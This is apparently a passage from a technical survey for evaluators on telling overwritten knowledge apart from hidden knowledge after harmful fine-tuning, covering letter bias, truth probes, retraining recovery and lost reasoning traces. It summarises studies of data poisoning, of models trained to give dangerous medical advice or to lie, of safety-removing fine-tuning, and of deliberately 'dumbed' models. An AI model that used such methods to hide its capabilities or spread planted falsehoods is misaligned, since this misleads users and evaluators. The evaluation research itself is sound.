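A preference for one letter can look almost exactly like lost knowledge. If the options are in random order and the model always answers D, it will get about 50 of the 200 questions right, choose the trained falsehood on 50, and choose the other options on 100. Gan, Liang and colleagues found this fault in models they had deliberately weakened (*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B on a smaller model's answers and then amplified the effect of the training. In the most extreme case, 97% of its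 new errors were answers of D, while no letter accounted for even 30% of the smaller model's errors. Llama models came to favour A instead.

When the researchers changed the order of the options, the preference stayed with the letter. They then estimated how much the training had raised each letter's score and subtracted that amount on new questions. This recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy, so at least that part of the loss was not caused by missing knowledge. Evaluators should therefore test the options in several orders and count errors by letter as well as by content.

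#### Attractive wrong answers

Real models that lack a fact do not guess evenly, as the example assumes they do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially among more accurate models.

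Attractive wrong options can make lost knowledge look like overwritten knowledge. Suppose the trained falsehoods were also the most attractive wrong options, and a model that had merely lost the facts chose them in 87% of its 150 errors. That would be about 130 errors, the same number as in the overwritten model. An attractive wrong option can also pull a score below 25% even if the model isn't avoiding the truth.

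Researchers who write their own training data can prevent this by randomly choosing which of the three wrong options to teach for each question. Errors from lost knowledge should then fall on the taught option a third of the time, however tempting the options are. With an existing dataset, the evaluator can check which wrong option the matched control ranks highest, even on questions it gets right. The evidence of overwriting is strongest where the harmful model chooses the taught option but the control ranks a different wrong option above it.

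### A stable MMLU score with false written answers

A model can keep its letter-scored MMLU accuracy while giving false answers in conversation. MMLU may barely test the facts the model gets wrong, such as the position of the spleen, or the model may have learned to write false sentences without changing how it ranks option letters. In either case, the score is evidence that most of the tested knowledge remains accessible in that format, but little evidence of whether the model will state it to a user.

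Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give an example of a narrow change. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false fact and used a method that translates the model's internal activity into words. When the original model had to repeat a false fact, the translation included words such as "false" and "wrong". After training, those words were no more common for the trained fact than for honest statements of true facts, but they still appeared for other falsehoods. Scores on MMLU and two other capability tests did not change beyond noise. But the trained models had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, so the tests missed this loss as well as the changed fact.

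Medical models show the same split on exams much closer to the subject of their training. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on either sound or harmful recommendations for real patient notes. The harmfully trained model recommended vaccines in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% for the control. On MedQA, a medical exam, the two scored 78.9% and 81.9% respectively.

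The paper describes the exam scores of the harmful and control models as similar, but this is not quite right for every model. On another exam, MedMCQA, the vaccine model trailed its control by 3.7 points, with a standard error of about one point. A model trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations trailed by 6.5 points on PubMedQA, about three standard errors. But a model trained to order unnecessary scans did slightly better than its control on all three exams. All of these differences are much smaller than the change in the models' advice.

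Poisoning a model's original training data can have a similar effect. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, although their scores on standard medical tests matched those of clean models. Su and colleagues' evil-character models also kept their MMLU scores while giving malicious advice.

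An evaluator can test for such a split by taking the medical questions from MMLU, removing the options, and asking them as ordinary user questions. The starting model and matched control should answer the same open questions, since these are often harder than the originals. If the harmful model falls behind only when it has to write the answer, it is much more likely that it has learned to give wrong answers, provided graders have first ruled out format failures and reasoning errors.

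### What can mislead a probe

A probe meant to detect the truth can instead learn to detect the model's own answer, because the two usually coincide. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on the ally's questions had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival's, meaning it almost always scored false values above true ones. A probe fitted on both kinds of question scored 1.000 on the same activations. In the ally's questions, the true value was always the expected answer, so the fitting data could not determine which of the two the probe would follow.

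The same problem arises if an evaluator fits a probe on questions that a harmful model still answers truthfully. A low score on the model's medical falsehoods may then mean only that the probe follows the model's answers. The fitting data should include questions that the model answers falsely, with the truth as the label. Jayabahu's experiment was easier than most real cases because the prompt stated the secret value, whereas an evaluator usually has to recover a fact stored in the weights.

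Evaluators also have to decide whether to fit a new probe after training. Jayabahu compared prompts given to one unchanged Llama model. For one prompt, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on the rival's questions, while a probe carried over from another prompt had 0.986. Fine-tuning makes the choice harder because it can change how the model represents truth. In the Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, the cosine between the old and new probes was only about 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They used new probes for their main results and then checked the old one, which showed equal or larger effects. Reporting both is sensible because agreement makes it less likely that the choice of probe produced the result.

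A probe fitted well on one subject may not work on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail to transfer to new tasks, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt them. A probe fitted on statements about cities should therefore pass a test on undisputed medical facts before anyone uses it to study medical falsehoods.

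Context can also change a probe's reading without any training. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in a model's prompt, an ordinary truth probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, although the model often abandoned the false claim under pressure. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the reading of a probe fitted on a model's first answers followed whichever answer the model held after the user replied.

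Conversely, a model may believe an implanted fact even when a probe can tell it apart from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". Their stricter probes detected most implanted falsehoods, but the probes may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, which included unusually many words that express surprise.

*My Answer is C* reports that option probabilities can disagree with a model's written answers, even when the prompt forces the reply to start with a letter. A model can also seem to lose or regain a fact because someone changed the wrong options. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answered questions whose wrong options were popular names or terms. About 29% of their errors were on questions they answered correctly when the wrong options were obscure.

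An alternative is to show the model one statement at a time and ask whether it is correct. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes this method, which divides the probability of "correct" by the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect" to get a score. This removes the competition between options, but a model that has learned to call true statements false could still give the wrong judgement.

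Finally, a probe may recover a true fact that the model cannot use when it answers, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. A high AUROC therefore does not prove that the model can still give the right answer. To test that, an evaluator has to intervene, for example by briefly retraining the model, and see whether it starts giving the right answer again.

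## Whether brief retraining brings the accuracy back

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly and 64% after training on bad medical advice. An evaluator then trains the model briefly on correct answers about the heart and tests it on questions about the nervous system. If the model scores nearly 80% again, the retraining data can't have supplied the answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

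*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) made this idea precise for machine unlearning, which tries to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to build weapons. In one of its examples, unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948, only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. Mathematically, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but if a model regains answers that no one could have guessed from the retraining data, the mutual information was not zero.

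### What the retraining data may contain

| Retraining data | What a recovery shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tested questions, with correct answers | Little, unless it is much faster than learning from scratch | The training supplies the answers |
| Other questions of the same kind | The facts were still in the weights | Some questions may give away the answers to others |
| Unrelated data | The same, with less risk of giving answers away | A failure to recover means little |

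*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared all three, using equal amounts of data. Retraining on the forgotten texts restored accuracy fastest, while other data worked more slowly. Recovery after training on unrelated data is therefore the most convincing evidence but also the hardest to get. However, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the accuracy that two unlearning methods had removed.

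Retraining on questions of the same kind is a good compromise if the questions are independent of one another, which takes some work to arrange. Deeb and Roger began with 3,260 questions on biological and cyber weapons and had 785 left after removing duplicates, near-duplicates and questions that tested a common skill. Their aggressive filtering removed many questions they could have kept, but it let them retrain a model for longer without worrying that they were teaching it the answers.

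### Facts that returned after practice on other facts

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used invented facts to control exactly what a model knew. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, then on questions about details such as those people's birthdays, universities and employers. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

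To see whether the old facts had survived, they took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%. Scoring was stricter after retraining, when the whole answer had to match instead of only the first token, so the comparison if anything understates the recovery. Half of the old questions is a lot of retraining, but it could not have taught the model the answers to the other half, because one person's birthday gives no information about another's.

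Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost *task alignment*, the ability to apply its knowledge to the questions. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training had, apparently undoing it. Freezing the lowest layers while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. Capabilities that seemed lost came back after a few training steps on a related task. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) explained forgetting as a change in which task a model infers from its prompt, and found that a different prompt could restore lost capabilities.

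Zheng and colleagues also tested a case of safety-degrading fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, first used by Qi and colleagues, that teach a model to be an absolutely obedient agent. The share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0% to 99.8%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten other harmful requests and trained the obedient model on these refusals, which lowered the share to 0.77%.

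This is weaker evidence than the biographies. Ten refusals can teach a model to refuse whether or not any earlier safety training survives, and the experiment had no comparison with a model that had never had safety training. The test also counted only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. One of the ten refusals even answered a harmless question, "How can I legally evict a tenant?"

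In another experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on eight tasks in turn. It scored 71% on classifying statements about monetary policy right after learning that task, 0% after learning school science questions three tasks later, and 62% after the next task, arithmetic. Arithmetic problems can't have taught it about monetary policy. A score of exactly zero also suggests format failure, since guessing among the valid labels would get some answers right.

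### How old facts can disappear and return

Accuracy can even recover without retraining on old material. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on two sets of fictitious people, A and B. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves, and used one half for the people in A and the other for those in B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

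In a transformer with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of the facts about A collapsed to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined to 75%. In a transformer without those layers, recall fell as low as 12%. At that low point, 86% of the facts about A still had their correct answer ranked first among the answers in A's half, so the model was mostly ranking answers from B's half above the correct ones, rather than confusing the facts about A with one another. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

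#### Why the facts move together

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a very small network that stores pairs of keys and values. A key represents the question, such as a person's hometown, and the value is the answer. Each key is a mixture of two vectors:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All the facts share the vector μ, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A weight matrix W₁ turns each key kᵢ into a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. A normalization step then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns it into a probability for each answer.

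Learning a new fact changes W₁, which moves the hidden state of every other fact by an amount that depends on how much its key overlaps with the new fact's key. Since the specific parts of two keys hardly overlap, the overlap between any two keys is close to α. The new facts also have similar errors at first, because all their answers are in B's half while the model's predictions are spread over both halves. Every correction therefore pushes towards B's half. As a result, to a good approximation, every old hidden state moves in the same direction and at the same speed, which is α times the average push.

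This shift makes the answers in B's half more probable for every question, including questions about A. It barely changes how the facts about A differ from one another, so their order within A's half stays the same.

#### Why normalization reverses the shift

Normalization fixes the length of each hidden state, so a larger common part leaves less room for the part that identifies the particular fact. Early in training this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Later, when the specific parts point to the right answers, the common part drowns them out, and training reduces it. If s is the size of the common shift, its rate of change is approximately

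ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state and σ is the size of its fact-specific part. The shared margin, γ_sh, measures how strongly the common direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin, γ_ind, measures the same thing for the fact-specific parts. The shift grows while a further push in the common direction helps the model predict the new answers, and shrinks once the push does more harm than good by weakening the fact-specific parts.

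All the other factors are positive, so the sign of σγ_sh − σγ_ind determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. At the start γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, and both make the shift grow. Soon all the predictions have moved to B's half, where the common direction doesn't distinguish among the answers, so γ_sh falls to nearly zero. The shift keeps growing until the model has learned enough about the individual new facts for γ_ind to turn positive, and then it shrinks. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh. Nothing then reverses the shift, and in the simulations the facts about A never returned.

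Erosion, the part of the forgetting that is a real loss, has a different cause. The specific parts of the keys overlap slightly, so each new fact also moves some old facts more than others. No term reverses these small changes, and they accumulate for as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. When the small network got a fact about A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

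### Removing one direction of the update

Palit and colleagues then tested their explanation on OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model could already recall, then trained it on new facts about either invented people or real products. None of the new answers began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact.

At several points they computed the update to each of 112 weight matrices, which is its current value minus its value before fine-tuning. They then subtracted the update's top singular component, the single direction that accounts for the largest part of the update, typically about 15% of its squared size. If the new facts shift everything in the same direction, that shift should be concentrated in this component.

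| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The model can't have relearned them either, because this test involves no training.

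But subtracting the whole update would restore the starting model, so subtracting part of it might only return the model to an earlier point in training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models when they had learned the same share of new facts about products. When that share was 21%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 81%. At 34%, they recalled 88% and 73%, and at 66%, they recalled 79% and 72%. The edit therefore did more than return the model to an earlier point. An evaluator could easily try the edit on a harmful model trained with LoRA, where BA is already the whole update.

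When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts partly recovered as training continued, but when they were about real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to what the products have in common with their makers. A car's name suggests a carmaker, so the common direction stays useful and training never removes it.

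Bad medical advice is probably more like the products. Its answers share a subject, a tone and a tendency to be wrong, and all three keep helping the model predict the next answer, so it would be unwise to expect lost accuracy to return by itself during such training. The collapse also came early, by step 80 in OLMo, so a short fine-tuning run could end near the lowest point. Measuring accuracy at several checkpoints would show whether it did. These are extrapolations from one small language model, and the new facts it was trained on did not contradict the old ones.

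### Retraining after training on false answers

Deeb and Roger trained Llama 3 8B to contradict what it knew, using statements of every wrong option for each question. They also tested two standard unlearning methods. The questions came from MMLU, their filtered set on weapons, and a set on the years of historical events. They divided each set into five parts, retrained the model on four (628 questions), and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). For MMLU, each part covered different subjects to keep the parts independent.

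The measure of recovery was the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining the original model is a good precaution, because practice with the exam format might have raised its score too. For facts from the original training data, the ratio was at least 88% for every unlearning method, as long as it had not badly damaged performance on other material.

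This ratio can make a recovery look larger than it is. In the example at the start of this section, a model that stayed at 64% would already have a ratio of 80%, assuming that retraining left the original model at 80%. It is better to report the share of the lost points that came back:

share recovered = (A_retrained − A_harmful) / (A_start,retrained − A_harmful)

This would be zero for the model that stayed at 64%. The difference matters most for training on wrong options, which lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did, so a high ratio there may partly reflect knowledge that was never lost. The evidence of hidden knowledge is stronger for the other two methods.

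Most harmful datasets also differ from this one in giving a single false answer to each question. Here the model was trained on every wrong option, so it had no one falsehood to learn. Repeating one plausible falsehood might well overwrite more of the original knowledge, as it did in some of the models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on single false facts.

Recently learned facts were much harder to recover. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then applied the same methods. After training on wrong answers, the recovery ratio was below 35%. An evaluator who teaches a model invented facts to study their loss may therefore see permanent damage that would not occur with well-established facts. The result also depended on details of the data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally listed a few names twice with different years, and with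 that version retraining did bring the lost facts back.

### Fast recovery or fast relearning

If the retraining data include the tested facts, only the speed of recovery can be evidence of hidden knowledge, and speed can't be interpreted without a comparison. Deeb and Roger make this objection to earlier studies that counted the training steps a model needed to regain a fact. Nobody knows how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge rather than new learning.

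Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give an example of a proper comparison. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

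A third model, which started from random weights and learned to reproduce the formerly bilingual model's outputs, picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The advantage therefore came from something left in the formerly bilingual model's weights that did not show in its outputs. Without the English-only model for comparison, the formerly bilingual model's progress might have been ordinary learning.

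An evaluator studying medical knowledge will rarely have a copy of the model that was never trained on medical text. Invented facts can help show whether the retraining data reveal the answers. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never been trained on their invented birth years, it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Another option is to include questions that the starting model consistently got wrong. If retraining raises accuracy on these as much as on the questions the model used to answer correctly, it is probably teaching medicine or exam technique. The evaluator should also score every tested question, not only those that went from right to wrong. Otherwise, lucky guesses would look like a partial recovery.

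#### What else the retraining changes

The correct answers used for retraining may differ from the harmful ones in ways other than accuracy, such as length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The misalignment nearly vanished after 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

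They measured misalignment rather than knowledge, but the same mistake is possible with accuracy. Retraining on short, correct exam answers may restore the format that a model lost while learning to write long advice. A simple control is to retrain another copy on questions that state which letter to write. If that copy's accuracy also returns, the problem was format failure.

Even with the format matched, accuracy could recover quickly either because the model had learned to answer wrongly or because its knowledge was hidden. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to record the probability the model gives each answer option before retraining.

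Recovery also does not show that the missing ability was factual knowledge. Jain and colleagues revived procedural capabilities, and reasoning can similarly return after a few updates.

### When the accuracy stays down

Failure to restore a model's accuracy is weak evidence that it has lost the facts. Xu and colleagues found models whose accuracy had collapsed on both the material they were meant to forget and everything else. Different prompts, worked examples and changes in numerical precision failed to restore accuracy, but retraining succeeded. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was lost.

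Retraining can also fail because of its settings. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested the model after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result. They needed a wider search for a model that other researchers had deliberately made hard to fine-tune. With that search, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Choosing the best of many results inflates the score slightly, so the comparison models need the same search.

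Practice on some questions may also fail to help with others because the damage was specific to each question. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) show that such effects can spread unpredictably. They trained Llama-2-7B on two-option questions with random answers. When the training questions came from a set of easy school science questions, the model still answered 86% of new questions from that set correctly. But models trained on random science answers began to guess when asked whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could still mostly identify the right answers, even on tasks where the model had started to guess. If the damage can miss related questions and affect unrelated ones, the repair may too.

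Deeb and Roger expect their method to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of a model's weights. But they did check that it could find facts they knew were hidden. They trained a model on invented birth years with the upper half of its layers frozen. Then they froze the lower half and trained the upper half to suppress some of those years but still output the others. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell to 35%, although the layers originally trained on them were unchanged. Retraining on some of the suppressed years quickly brought accuracy on the other suppressed years back to 83%.

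A similar check would make a failed recovery in a harmful model more informative. The evaluator could train a copy of the starting model to hide some medical facts in the same way, then give it the same retraining as the harmful model. If the facts return in the copy but not in the harmful model, the failure is less likely to be due to a poor choice of learning rate or retraining data, and more likely to be due to overwritten knowledge.

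## Whether recall or reasoning was lost

Brief retraining can show that a lost ability is still in the weights, but not whether the model had trouble recalling facts or reasoning from them. An MMLU score can't show this either, because many of the questions need only recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives the example of a Logical Fallacies question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A model can answer immediately if it remembers the term "appeal to ignorance", but it can't work out the term if it has never seen it.

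Letter scoring makes the problem worse because the model writes nothing before it answers. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a single pass through a model's layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it can't carry out a procedure whose length depends on the problem. Writing out the steps removes that limit. A model could therefore lose its ability to reason in writing while keeping its letter-scored accuracy.

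Writing out the reasoning does little to improve accuracy on many questions. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models with and without a chain of thought. On MMLU, accuracy was almost the same either way unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the mathematics tests, some gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. Those models are old, but *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the American law school admission test, reports a similar result for a later one. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points in the logical reasoning section and by only 0.2 in reading comprehension.

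The answer format matters too. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares several ways of stopping models from reasoning. The choice of method hardly affected accuracy on yes-or-no questions, had a modest effect on multiple-choice questions, and made a difference of about 15 points on open-ended questions.

### With and without written reasoning

An evaluator can score the harmful model and its matched control on the same questions with and without a chain of thought. Suppose the control answers 60% of a set of calculation questions correctly without a chain of thought and 85% with it, a gain of 25 points. If the harmful model scores 59% and 66%, it has lost most of the benefit of written reasoning. If it scores 45% and 70%, it still gains 25 points, and missing knowledge is a more likely explanation for its lower scores. But a smaller gain does not prove that reasoning was damaged, because a model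 that has learned to answer wrongly can also lose more accuracy on written answers than on letter choices.

The score without reasoning is useful only if the model answers directly. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B-Base an empty reasoning block (the part of a response set aside for reasoning), but the model usually wrote out its working afterwards.

Long mathematics problems are a more sensitive test because small errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and training lowers this to 97%. Its accuracy on one-step problems falls by two points, but on 20-step problems it falls from 82% to 54%. The loss should grow with difficulty until the problems are so hard that even the original model usually fails. A model that has only stopped writing its answers in the required format should lose a similar share of its correct answers at every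 level of difficulty.

MATH-500 is a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. At levels 1 and 2, Sheikh's starting model solved every problem when it reasoned and 58% with an empty reasoning block and a limit of 256 tokens. At level 4, it solved 88% when it reasoned and 17% with the empty block and 256-token limit. These are rough figures from one attempt per problem, but they show how much more the harder problems depend on reasoning. The token limit also has to be generous, because a low limit could make a long-winded model look like a poor reasoner. On problems at levels 3 to 5, the same model solved 67.2% within 2,048 tokens and 94.7% within 16,384.

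### Sorting the questions

Another approach is to compare questions that mainly need recall with questions that mainly need reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by how much the model has to transform the information it retrieves. Most tasks need both, so Wang and colleagues treat recall and reasoning as the ends of a continuum and sort tests by whichever dominates.

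In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to score the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Scores ran from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning, and questions above 0.5 formed the reasoning group. The scoring rules heavily favour arithmetic. A question gains 0.5 for containing numbers and 0.3 for each calculation it requires, and loses 0.4 if its answer appears word for word in science textbooks. Inference in the humanities counts as recall, so a multi-step legal question used as an example in the prompt scores only 0.35. A model that had lost its legal reasoning would therefore appear to have lost its legal knowledge.

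The scores correlated strongly with a direction in the models' activations, at 0.84 for Llama-3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. This supports the sorting less than it seems to, because Hong and colleagues computed the direction from groups of questions formed partly with the same scores. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary, and some questions fell on the opposite side from their label.

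Sorting whole subjects is cruder. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, a study of how much data and how many parameters different skills need. They listed 33 of MMLU's 57 subjects as tests of knowledge and left out the other 24 as based on reasoning or unclear. They used programming tests to represent reasoning so that they would not have to define it. They counted a subject as knowledge if answering its questions required prior knowledge of the field, so the 33 include College Physics and Professional Medicine. The question about the surgeon and the parathyroid glands comes from Professional Medicine, and it requires the model to combine three facts. Anatomy is not among the 33. An evaluator who wants questions that need only recall would have to choose differently.

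Even experts often disagree about whether a question tests knowledge or reasoning. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on questions that experts had labelled as one or the other. On 100 new questions, half of each kind, the classifier matched the labels 81% of the time and a medical expert 79%. The classifier marked only 32.8% of the questions in 11 biomedical tests as mainly reasoning.

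Misclassifying questions as recall or reasoning makes the difference between the two losses look smaller than it is. Suppose a model loses ten points on reasoning questions and none on recall questions, but 20% of the questions in each group belong in the other. The measured losses are then eight points and two, so the measured difference is six points instead of ten.

Reasoning questions also tend to be longer, so a rule based only on word count matched the experts' labels 72% of the time. A model that had become worse at reading long prompts would seem to have lost reasoning ability. Comparing questions of similar length reduces this risk.

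### Models that stop writing their reasoning

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from reasoning before it answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four open reasoning models with LoRA on 2,674 chemistry questions. The target answers contained an explanation and a final answer but no separate reasoning trace. They then counted how often each model wrote a complete trace, meaning a non-empty one that a program could separate from the answer, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

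The table shows the results before and after training, in percent, using each model's default format for data without traces. Each figure comes from 256 questions, and the figures after training are averages over two runs.

| Model | Chemistry: complete traces | Chemistry: accuracy | GSM8K: complete traces | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: accuracy with a complete trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 0.0 | 28.9 → 54.1 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 96.8 → 98.4 |
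| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 → 0.2 | 32.4 → 54.5 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 89.2 → 76.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 → 0.0 | 34.0 → 53.5 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.4 | 94.5 → 92.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 → 59.2 | 23.8 → 19.9 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 96.9 → 92.2 |

On chemistry, three of the models almost entirely stopped writing traces while their accuracy rose above 50%, so accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement.

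Twist and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 98.4% when it wrote a complete reasoning trace, so it had become less likely to reason properly rather than worse at reasoning. Its reasoning block was empty in 21.7% of responses and unfinished in 18.2%. Unfinished traces seem to have counted as wrong, since Olmo-3-7B's correct answers with a complete trace account for its entire score (44.9% × 92.2% = 41.4%). If so, Qwen3-8B was correct in about 93% of the responses with an empty block, and nearly all of its lost accuracy came from unfinished traces. It may still have reasoned when the block was empty, because the training had taught it to explain its answers outside the block.

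Llama-R1-8B, by contrast, lost accuracy even when it wrote a complete trace. In a second version of the experiment, where the training data included an empty reasoning block, all its GSM8K traces stayed complete, but its accuracy was only 70.1%. The model probably became worse at solving the problems, and counting complete traces alone would not have shown this.

#### What preserved the traces

Ordinary training on an answer with an empty reasoning block teaches the model to leave the block empty. Twist and colleagues tried excluding the block from the training loss, so that the model learned only from the rest of the text. They also tried training on the answer alone, and adding reasoning traces written by GPT-5-mini.

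All three methods kept nearly every GSM8K trace complete in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, with little or no loss of accuracy. On chemistry, the two masking methods kept 75% to 83% of these models' traces complete, but accuracy rose less than after ordinary training. Using GPT-5-mini traces kept about 98% or more complete. In Llama-R1-8B, all three methods also kept nearly every GSM8K trace complete, but accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 68% and 78%.

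None of the methods fully worked for Olmo-3-7B. After training on the GPT-5-mini traces, only 21.9% of its GSM8K responses had complete traces, fewer than after ordinary training. It did best with ordinary training on data that included an empty block, which kept traces complete in 79.7% of responses. Most of its unfinished GSM8K traces ended before the length limit, so raising the limit would not have helped.

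Training on harmless data has had similar effects. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models no longer used their reasoning mode after training to assign codes to tumour diagnoses. A reasoning model trained on bad medical advice without reasoning traces may therefore stop reasoning because of the format, whatever the advice says. A matched control trained in the same format would probably show much of the same loss.

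### Free and forced accuracy

Free accuracy is a model's score when it chooses whether to reason first. For forced accuracy, the evaluator begins the response with the marker that opens the reasoning block, and the model continues from there. If r is the share of questions on which the model chooses to reason, then roughly

A_free = r × A_reasoning + (1 − r) × A_direct

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it reasons and 40% of the time when it answers directly. If training lowers the share of questions on which it reasons from 100% to 20%, its accuracy falls from 95% to 51%, even though it reasons as well as before. If it is forced to reason on every question, its accuracy stays at 95%.

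Forced accuracy is also a fairer measure than accuracy on only the questions where a model wrote a complete trace, since a model may still reason mainly on the questions it finds easy. When the evaluator opens the block every time, the model has to attempt every question.

Sheikh used both measures on two models, one previously trained on 579 solutions repeated about eight times each and the other on 4,480 solutions without repeats. After brief further training on everyday instructions, neither model opened its reasoning block by itself. Their free accuracy differed by 9.7 points and their forced accuracy by 35.4 points, so the free scores hid most of the difference. The better model still solved 94.7% of the problems when forced, as many as before the instruction training. An evaluator who saw only its free score could have mistaken a change of habit for a loss of ability.

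The other model solved 59.3% when forced, down from 95.4%, and it often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Adding the word "Wait" when it stopped too early recovered 41% of the accuracy it had lost relative to the better model. Sheikh then trained it for twenty updates on examples of reasoning about everyday prompts, with almost no mathematics, and this closed 98% of the gap. The model had evidently kept its mathematical ability and lost only the habit of reasoning through to the end.

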